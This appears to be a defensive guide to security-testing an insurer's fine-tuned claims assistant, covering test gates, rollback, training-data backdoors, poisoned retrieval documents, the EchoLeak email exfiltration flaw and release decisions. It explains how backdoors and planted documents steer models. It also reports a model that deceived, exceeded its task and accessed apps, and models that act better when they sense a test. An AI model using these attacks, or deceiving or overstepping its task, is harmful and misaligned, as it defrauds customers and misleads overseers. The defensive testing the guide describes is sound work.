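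The insurer could use the method for its injection filter if the filter is a single layer of this kind. A certificate could then replace the monthly check that the retrained filter still catches a given share of familiar attacks, but not the adaptive attacks. For the assistant itself, the insurer would have to certify billions of weights against a requirement about refunds that depend on long conversations and several tools, which is far beyond anything in these experiments.

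### The monthly fine-tuning, step by step

After each fine-tuning, the insurer runs the cheapest tests first, so that a bad model fails before anyone spends days on it:

| Order | Tests | Time | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of the new file; unit tests of the loader, permission rules and refund limits | 10 minutes | Any check fails |
| 2 | Early-warning suite: 50 malicious emails, 50 honest requests and 20 collision questions, once each | 1 hour | The results are clearly worse than last month's |
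| 3 | All 500 core cases, with ten runs of each email; all 100 collision questions; past findings; the validation run for signs of poisoned training data | One night | Any gate misses its threshold |
| 4 | 200 attempts to extract each of the 50 planted transcripts | One day | Any invented claim number appears |
| 5 | The 60 hidden emails; 20 adaptive attacks with up to 100 revisions each | Several days | Any unrequested refund or message goes out |

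The extraction test comes before the adaptive attacks because it needs no outside testers and because the new transcripts are the only certain change. The insurer skips the tests with edited photographs if the classifier's file and threshold are unchanged, since the classifier shares no weights with the assistant. The insurer also skips the penetration test and the red-team exercise unless the change is major.

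June's model would fail at step 3 because it attempts a refund or message in response to 17 malicious emails that May's model resisted. May's model stays in service while the assistant team looks for the cause.

Training June's model again with another seed could produce a better one, since seeds make a real difference, but each retry also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If an unacceptable model has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of five such models will pass 41% of the time. The insurer therefore allows one retry a month and tests the new model on hidden emails that the team hasn't used before. If the new model also fails, the team has to change the data or the training method.

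Some problems will appear only after release. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria for when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. The insurer goes back to the previous model if:

- the assistant makes an unrequested payment or sends an unrequested message;
- a customer receives another customer's data because of something the model wrote;
- blocked attempts at unrequested refunds, measured per 10,000 conversations, reach twice the previous month's rate.

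Before the insurer switches back to the previous model, an employee runs the same attack against it, which takes a few minutes. If that model also fails, switching back won't help, so the insurer stops the assistant from handling refunds. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means, which here means employees handle the refunds.

Rolling back only the weights can also create an untested combination, such as May's model with July's system prompt. The insurer therefore stores each approved model with its prompt, filter settings and tool descriptions, and restores them as a set. ETSI recommends that operators ensure they can restore a known good state. The insurer rehearses the restoration every three months in the staging copy and runs the early-warning suite on the result, because an untested backup may be missing a file.

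## Retesting when a data source is added

The insurer can change how its assistant behaves without training the model or editing any code, simply by giving it something new to read. The tests that a new source calls for depend on where its text ends up:

- **Training data** changes the model. What the model learns stays in the weights even after the insurer deletes the data.
- **A document store** changes what the model reads. The weights stay the same, and deleting a document mostly ends its influence.
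- **A connected tool or feed**, such as a mailbox, adds a live channel. If outsiders can write to it, its contents may be hostile an hour after the test.

One source can do all three. For example, an email arrives in a mailbox, the indexing software copies it into the document store, a customer asks about it, and the transcript of that conversation is added to next month's training data.

### Poisoned training data

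A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

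The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included only 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The backdoors made models produce gibberish, and Anthropic describes them as simple, with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

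Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the insurer's situation. They taught a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The insurer therefore can't count on many clean transcripts to dilute a few hundred poisoned ones.

However, the researchers wrote both the request and the answer in every poisoned example. A customer writes only their own side of a transcript, and the insurer trains its model to imitate the other side. To plant a refund trigger, a fraudster would need either access to the files or transcripts in which the assistant or an employee had already done what the fraudster wanted. A contractor who cleans up the transcripts is probably a greater danger than a customer.

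### Looking for a trigger that nobody knows

Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because the attacker knows the phrase and the tester doesn't. The system could pass all 3,000 runs and still pay out every time the attacker uses the phrase. Tests of general ability don't help much either, since the poisoned Llama models performed about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

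The insurer has three other ways to reduce the risk.

**Provenance records** show which account each transcript came from, who handled it and whether anyone edited it. If the insurer later suspects an account, it can use these records to remove all of that account's transcripts, then fine-tune again from an earlier model. The records don't reveal whether a transcript is poisoned.

**Data screening** means looking for traces of an attack, such as the same odd phrase in 50 transcripts or refunds that match no claim. Souly and colleagues note that the defender can inspect the poisoned examples after the attacker has committed to them. But they also cite research in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so screening can't rule out a backdoor.

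**Backdoor scanning** examines the finished model. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to repeat the examples that poisoned them:

1. It prompts the model to reproduce text that it has memorised.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from that text.
3. It puts each phrase into prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may concentrate on the phrase whatever the rest of the prompt contains, or its output may become unusually predictable.
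4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A sample of 13 is small enough that this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A refund backdoor might be hard to find because the claim number and the amount would also vary.

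Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component among several. It needs the model's weights, so the insurer can use it, but a company that reaches its model through a provider's interface can't.

A scan can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found phrases like "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester would have known from them to try triggers related to deployment.

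Before relying on these checks, the insurer should test them on a backdoor it has planted itself. It fine-tunes a spare copy of the model on data that includes 250 transcripts in which an invented phrase leads to a refund. After confirming that the phrase triggers refunds, it runs the screening and the scanner. If both miss the planted backdoor, a clean result for the real model is little evidence that it has no backdoor.

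### Poisoned documents

An attacker who can add texts to the document store can change the system's answers without changing the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a standard collection and chose a false answer to each. For each question, they added five short texts to a store of about 2.7 million. Each text began with the question, so that a search would find it, and continued with an invented passage that supported the false answer. The system, using Google's PaLM 2 as the model, gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

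Both parts of the text were necessary. When the researchers planted only copies of the question, the search returned them every time, but only 3% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. None of the texts in the main attack contained an instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may miss them. Someone could use the same method to make the insurer's assistant tell customers that windscreen claims have no excess.

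The models in that study are old, the questions had short factual answers, and the system retrieved each text whole. Many real systems split documents into chunks and use a second model, called a reranker, to sort the search results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o and found that these two steps reduced its success rate from 88% to 13%. They then designed an attack that accounted for both steps, and it succeeded 92% of the time. In the main version, the attacker could practise on models of the same type as the target's.

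A team that tested only with the 2024 attack could easily conclude that its document store was fairly safe, a false sense of security that *Confundo* (2026) warns about. The insurer's testers should therefore adapt the planted documents to its chunk size and reranker, and repeat the test when either changes.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models and found attack success rates ranging from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are enough to suggest a real difference between those two models, but not between GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%).

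Defences need testing with different numbers of planted documents. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) asked each question with clean and poisoned documents, each with the defence on and off. One detector, which looked for unusual retrieval scores, stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when one passage was planted but none when five were, presumably because the search returned only five passages, leaving no clean ones for comparison.

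The four conditions also show when a defence does harm. In one set of questions with a single planted passage, the model endorsed the attacker's answer 35% of the time. With an added instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, it did so 61% of the time. The instruction stopped some attacks but caused more to succeed, so a team that counted only the attacks it stopped would have missed the harm.

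### Harmless documents

A data source can change how a model behaves even if it contains no malicious documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. With the passages, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was still 7.9% in cases where all the retrieved passages were safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed, rising from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe passages. Models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a text about how police track cars into advice on evading the police.

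A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found a weaker effect in tests of five open models on 346 harmful questions. All five became less safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, harmful responses rose clearly in only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, Qwen's response stated that the documents didn't answer the question, then answered it from the model's own knowledge. Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

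The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so they don't show how common the problem is. But both found that a safety test without documents is a poor guide to a system that retrieves them. If the insurer adds a staff guide to spotting staged accidents, it should check whether the assistant will now help a customer stage one, which R1 to R5 don't cover.

### A live channel: EchoLeak

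In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

The outsider controlled only the text of the email, but Copilot could read every email and file the employee could. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot might retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider's server without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

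Copilot had three relevant defences: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a list of sites the software could load images from. Each could stop a simple attack, but the researchers found a way past all three.

An integration test could have revealed the problem. The tester puts a marker in a confidential file, sends an email from an outside account, asks Copilot an ordinary question, and watches for any outgoing request that contains the marker. The tester also needs to repeat the test with the classifier switched off, because an email that the classifier blocks can't test the link filter or the list of sites. A unit test would help too. The tester gives the display software prepared answers containing every type of link and image it supports, and checks which ones make it contact an outside server.

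Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products. A system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant already has access to private data, so for each new source the insurer should check whether outsiders can write to that source and whether the assistant's answers can send anything out.

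### Admitting a new source

The insurer keeps a new source disconnected from the live assistant until it has answered four questions in the staging copy.

1. **Who can write to it?** The list includes people who write indirectly, such as a garage whose notes an employee pastes into a report. The tester then tries to add a document from an account that shouldn't be able to.
2. **Whose permissions apply?** The assistant may search the source with the customer's rights or with those of a service account that can see everything. The tester repeats the 1,000 searches with the wrong customer's credentials.
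3. **What can a planted document cause?** The tester starts with a harmless marker, then plants a false fact in one document and in five, then an instruction to pay a refund, and finally an instruction to send data out. The last two tests run with all defences on and with each one off in turn.
4. **Have results on the old sources changed?** The tester runs the 500 core cases with the source connected and disconnected, keeping the model, prompt and date the same.

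The fourth question can reveal a problem that involves no attacker. Suppose the search found the right policy text for 194 of the 200 honest requests before the insurer added a source, but for only 171 afterwards. The new documents may use customers' everyday language and so rank above the policy texts, pushing them out of the results.

### The shared mailbox

Suppose the insurer wants to connect the assistant to a shared repairs mailbox that receives emails from garages, loss adjusters and members of the public. Until now, the assistant has read only emails that the mail system files under one customer's claim. Messages in the shared mailbox often mention several claims or none.

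| Requirement | Does it reopen? | What the insurer tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no customer receives another's data | Yes, because one email may discuss several customers | 1,000 searches with the wrong credentials, on invented emails that each mention two customers |
| R2: no unrequested refunds or messages | Yes, because anyone can send instructions by a new route | The 300 malicious emails, ten times each, through this mailbox; 20 new adaptive attacks |
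| R3: only verified models and approved data | Yes, because nobody approves an email before the assistant reads it | False facts in one email and in five; a check that the fine-tuning software rejects unscreened transcripts that quote the mailbox |
| R4: nobody can extract training transcripts | At the next fine-tuning, if transcripts quote the emails | Attempts to extract details from invented emails quoted in planted transcripts |
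| R5: small edits rarely get a photograph passed | Only if attached photographs go to the classifier | The evasion tests again, without compression |

R5 is easy to overlook. Photographs that arrive by email skip the upload page's compression, which stopped 8 of the 31 successful edits in the substitute-model test.

Suppose 37 of the 1,000 searches return another customer's details, and the model attempts a refund or message in 96 of the 3,000 runs, compared with 24 by the old route. The tester reads the recorded prompts and finds that the indexing software labels everything in the shared mailbox "internal", including emails from strangers.

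The insurer makes four changes. It indexes an email only if it can match the email to exactly one claim, and only the login of the customer who made that claim can find it. It labels emails by sender instead of by mailbox. Once a conversation includes anything retrieved from the mailbox, an employee has to approve any refund or outgoing message. It also keeps attached photographs away from the classifier and leaves conversations that quote the mailbox out of the training data.

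With the last change, R4 and R5 no longer reopen. The insurer reruns the tests for R1 to R3. It also reruns the use case test, because honest customers may now wait longer for their refunds. The connection also counts as a new tool under the insurer's definition of a major change, so the insurer must run the penetration test and red-team exercise before launch.

### Every change and its tests

In this table, the "monthly sequence" is the five-step series of tests run after each fine-tuning, and the "full evaluation" is that sequence plus the penetration test and the red-team exercise.

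| Change | Tests it calls for |
|---|---|
| System prompt, filter threshold or tool description | Ten-minute checks at once; all 500 core cases overnight |
| Permission rules or document labels | Unit tests of the rules; 1,000 searches with the wrong credentials |
| Chunk size, reranker or other search settings | Marker searches; planted documents adapted to the new settings; core cases |
| Fine-tuning on the usual kind of data | Data screening; backdoor scan; monthly sequence |
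| New kind of training data | Provenance check; data screening; backdoor scan; full evaluation |
| New base model, compression level or training method | File checks; backdoor scan; full evaluation with newly developed attacks |
| New documents from existing, approved writers | Marker search; core cases, including whether the right policy texts still come up |
| New document store, or new people who can write to an old one | Admission procedure; planted false facts and instructions |
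| New live channel or tool | Admission procedure; test for data leaving the system; full evaluation |
| Higher refund limit | Unit tests at the new boundary; full evaluation |
| Image classifier retrained or its threshold changed | Evasion tests; 500 genuine photographs |
| New model or version as judge | 200 answers that people have labelled; last month's stored answers rescored |
| Results that change for no known reason | Full evaluation |
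| No major change for a year | Full evaluation with current attacks |

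## Deciding on release and keeping the record

After each round of tests, the insurer has to decide which findings should hold up the release. Automatic gates settle the clear cases. A person has to judge the rest, such as a weakness that the red team found by a route no gate measures.

### Grading a finding

The insurer gives each finding points for four things:

- **Harm:** 1 for a nuisance, 2 for lost money, and 3 for exposed private data or a false message in the insurer's name.
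- **Reach:** 1 more if an attacker can use the same weakness on many claims or customers.
- **Reversibility:** 1 more if nobody can undo the harm.
- **Attacker effort:** 1 less if the attack takes rare access or weeks of work.

| Finding | Harm | Reach | Reversibility | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search of the shared mailbox returns other customers' details | 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
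| A garage note triggers refunds | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Edited photographs pass as genuine | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| An email makes the assistant answer in verse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A total of 4 or 5 blocks the release until the developers have fixed the problem. With a 3, they must either fix it or close the route before release. A 2 allows the release to go ahead under a restriction or extra monitoring, with a date set for the fix. The insurer can accept anything lower.

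The garage note gets no deduction for effort because hundreds of garages have a login and anyone can write a sentence. The photographs get a deduction because the fraudster has to train a substitute model first. They also get the point for reach because that model, once trained, works for any number of claims.

Adding up points is crude, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. The insurer chose these so that an irreversible leak of private data can never score below 3. Effort takes off only one point because that estimate goes out of date fastest. If someone publishes a tool that makes the edits, the photographs rise to 3 even though the system hasn't changed. The success rate has no separate column because it mostly affects effort. An attack that works one time in 20 takes the fraudster about 20 emails, which is hardly any work.

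### Fix, restrict, monitor or accept

For the garage note, the insurer could fix the confirmation step that let two of the eight attempts through. It could also restrict the assistant by blocking its access to garage notes. The insurer can do this the same day, but customers would then get poorer answers about their repairs. Finally, it could monitor the assistant by alerting an employee whenever the assistant requests a refund after reading a note. Monitoring works for refunds that the insurer holds until midnight, but not for disclosures.

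Acceptance means leaving the weakness in place, and one named person has to answer for it. That person should not come from the assistant team, which wants to release. For the photographs it is the head of fraud, whose budget bears the losses. The entry might read:

- The classifier passes 23 of 200 edited photographs, against a limit of 10.
- Until 31 March, an employee checks the photographs on every claim above £2,000.
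- The head of fraud accepts the remaining risk until that date.
- The acceptance ends early if losses from altered photographs exceed £5,000 in a month, or if someone publishes a tool for making the edits.

A temporary exception with no end date easily becomes permanent, especially after the person who signed it has left. The insurer's test plan also requires the owner to fix, rather than accept, any confirmed route to a harm that R1 or R2 forbids.

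### When the methods disagree

Suppose that none of the 3,000 runs of malicious emails leads to a payment, and then the red team gets one unrequested refund. Combining these results into one success in 3,001 tries, or 0.03%, would produce a meaningless figure, because the red team's attack was not drawn at random from the same set as the emails. The emails use 25 techniques, and the red team may have found a 26th, in which case both results are correct.

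The insurer holds the release and takes these steps:

1. **Repeat the attack exactly, 30 times.** Even 30 failures wouldn't cancel the finding, because the ledger shows a payment. They would only suggest that the attack works less than 10% of the time.
2. **Find out why the suite missed it.** Usually the suite has no case for that route. If the cause is instead a difference between the two test systems, the 3,000 clean runs are in doubt as well.
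3. **Write 20 variations.** If only the original works, the weakness may be narrow. If 12 of them work, blocking one phrase will achieve nothing.
4. **Grade the finding** like any other, whatever the suite's average.

If the red team fails for six weeks and then a nightly test produces a payment, the payment still counts. One success outweighs any number of failures, provided that somebody has checked that it isn't a false alarm from the judge.

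A model can also behave differently after release than it did in testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, with the shortcomings of each. Under fixed tests, it discusses "eval-awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave better in the test than in real use. So if the insurer's live assistant attempts forbidden refunds twice as often as the staging copy did under similar attacks, the insurer should go by the live figure.

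### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also failed to follow instructions in internal tests.

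These were alignment failures, meaning that the model did things its developer didn't want without any attacker being involved. They still matter for security because an assistant that exceeds its task could break R2 while reading a harmless email, and tests made up only of attacks might miss this.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model released earlier that month, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model has to pass before the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI also says it paused some training for two weeks after its models reached Hugging Face's systems, and that it strengthened its alignment thresholds. The accounts of the September decision don't give the score GPT-6.1 Astra needed or the score it got, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly it failed or whether it would have passed under the earlier thresholds.

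OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed seven weeks later, on 17 November, and has a section called "Blocker Deception". Outsiders can't tell from a later release whether the company improved the model, changed the threshold or did both. To let them check, a developer has to publish the threshold before it has the results. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it stopped the newer model, which must have made the decision easier. The insurer is in a similar position as long as May's model is good enough to keep in service.

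### A year of tests, and half the money

After its first year, the insurer has 2,000 automated cases: the 500 core cases, 60 past findings, and 1,440 malicious emails that its testers wrote at 120 a month. The cases average five runs each, so one pass takes 10,000 runs and costs $200 at an assumed $0.02 a run.

The core cases and past findings account for half of those runs. The insurer runs only these on 313 nights a year, at $100 a night, and runs everything on the other 52, at $200 a night. The hidden emails, adaptive attacks and extraction attempts add about $250 after each fine-tuning, or about $3,000 a year. The yearly total is $31,300 + $10,400 + $3,000 = $44,700.

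People cost far more. The hours below are assumptions, priced at $100 an hour for employees and outside testers alike:

| When | Work | Full budget | Half budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Read the failures; repair broken tests | 260 hours | 130 hours |
| After each fine-tuning | Write new emails; run adaptive attacks; check the judge; decide on release | 720 hours (12 times) | 240 hours (4 times) |
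| January, April, July, October | Rehearse restoring an old version; review accepted risks | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| February and August | Test the retrained classifier with edited photographs | 40 hours | 20 hours (February only) |
| May | Penetration test | 180 hours | 120 hours |
| June and July | Red-team exercise | 340 hours | 260 hours |
| August | Retest whatever the developers have fixed | 100 hours | 100 hours |
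| | **All hours** | 1,680 ($168,000) | 910 ($91,000) |
| | **Automated runs** | $44,700 | $13,800 |
| | **Total** | $212,700 | $104,800 |

With the full budget, the insurer connects the shared mailbox in September. The penetration test and red-team exercise done beforehand serve as both the yearly evaluation and the one required for a major change.

If its budget is halved, the insurer first cuts the testing of a system that hasn't changed. It runs the nightly cases only after an edit, on about 104 nights, and runs everything once a month. Next it reduces the number of releases by fine-tuning four times a year instead of twelve, which saves 480 hours, and it still runs every test on each new model. The assistant then learns from new transcripts more slowly, and a weakness in the model may last longer, although the insurer can still change the prompt or switch off a tool in the meantime. The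 insurer also postpones the mailbox, so the outside testers have less to cover.

If it needs to save more, it can run each core email three times a night instead of ten. Runs of the same email give such similar results that, by Kaur's formula, 900 runs are equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and 3,000 runs to about 350. It still runs each one ten times before a release, because its limit of 30 attempts assumes 3,000 runs.

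The insurer should keep the red-team exercise, even though cancelling it would save 340 hours, because no other item in the table is as likely to reveal an attack route that nobody has thought of. It should also keep the unit tests of its permission rules and refund limits, which take almost no time, and the retests of fixes, since a fix may not work.

### What an assessor needs

Suppose a regulator or a business customer asks in a year's time why the insurer released July's model. "All tests passed" would be no use to them. The insurer keeps a record for each release:

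| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Versions | Hashes of the model, filter and classifier; the base model's name; how many other candidates failed that month |
| Configuration | System prompt, filter threshold, tools, permission table, date in the prompt |
| Attack sets | The emails used, who wrote them, and which of them the developers had seen |
| Number of attempts | 3,000 runs of 300 emails, from 25 techniques; 20 adaptive attacks of up to 100 revisions, and whether they shared lessons |
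| Judge | The payment log, or the version of the judging model with its detection and false-alarm rates |
| Failures | Every one, including attempts that another control blocked |
| Untested routes | Instructions in garage notes, if the test database still has none |
| Accepted risks | The weakness, the restriction, the person answerable and the end date |

The number of rejected candidates is easy to leave out of the record, but it matters because a pass after a retry is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. The insurer also keeps the raw answers and logs so that an assessor can rescore them with a different judge. Few people should have access to the record, since it shows how to attack the system.

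Published system cards are a useful model for the layout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreak tests, multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and obeying restrictions, and for outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

A developer should pass part of the record on to whoever operates the system, as ETSI recommends. Suppose the insurer licenses its assistant to a small broker. The broker needs to know:

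- which version and configuration the insurer tested;
- which attacks worked, and how often;
- which controls the results depend on;
- which routes remain untested and which risks the insurer has accepted;
- which changes call for new tests, and how the insurer will announce its own.

The dependence on controls matters most, because a broker that reads only that no forbidden refund or message went out may remove the confirmation button to make refunds quicker. Some of the attempts the button had been stopping would then succeed. The insurer withholds the hidden emails, and gives working details of an unfixed attack only if the broker needs them to protect itself.

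### What binds and what is voluntary

Most documents that call for such tests have no legal force of their own. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which has two articles directly relevant to security testing.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Technical measures must, where appropriate, address threats including data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

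Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the largest ones. Their providers must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The article has applied since 2 August 2025.

Probably neither article applies to the insurer's assistant. In insurance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health policies, and a company that lightly fine-tunes a model doesn't normally take over the duties of the model's original provider. The insurer also pays refunds in pounds, so the Act applies to it only if it does business in the EU. Data protection law does apply to it, and a leak that breaks R1 could well break that law too.

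European standards can make compliance with the Act easier to show. According to Data Protection Report, a company that follows a standard listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Those standards had not yet come out in July, and the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. ETSI's EN 304 223, a separate standard, is already final, but following it doesn't by itself create the presumption.

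Conforming to EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it. Its "shall" provisions would bind the insurer if, for example, the broker wrote them into the licence. An assessor would then need an agreed way to check each provision, which a companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, is meant to provide. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026, so anyone who plans to claim conformity should first check whether ETSI has published it.

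Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

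The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, under the dates announced on 3 December, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

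An insurer that buys a model from one of the six developers can ask to see whatever the developer's auditor produces, but a report on the developer's controls won't cover the insurer's own prompts, tools and permissions.
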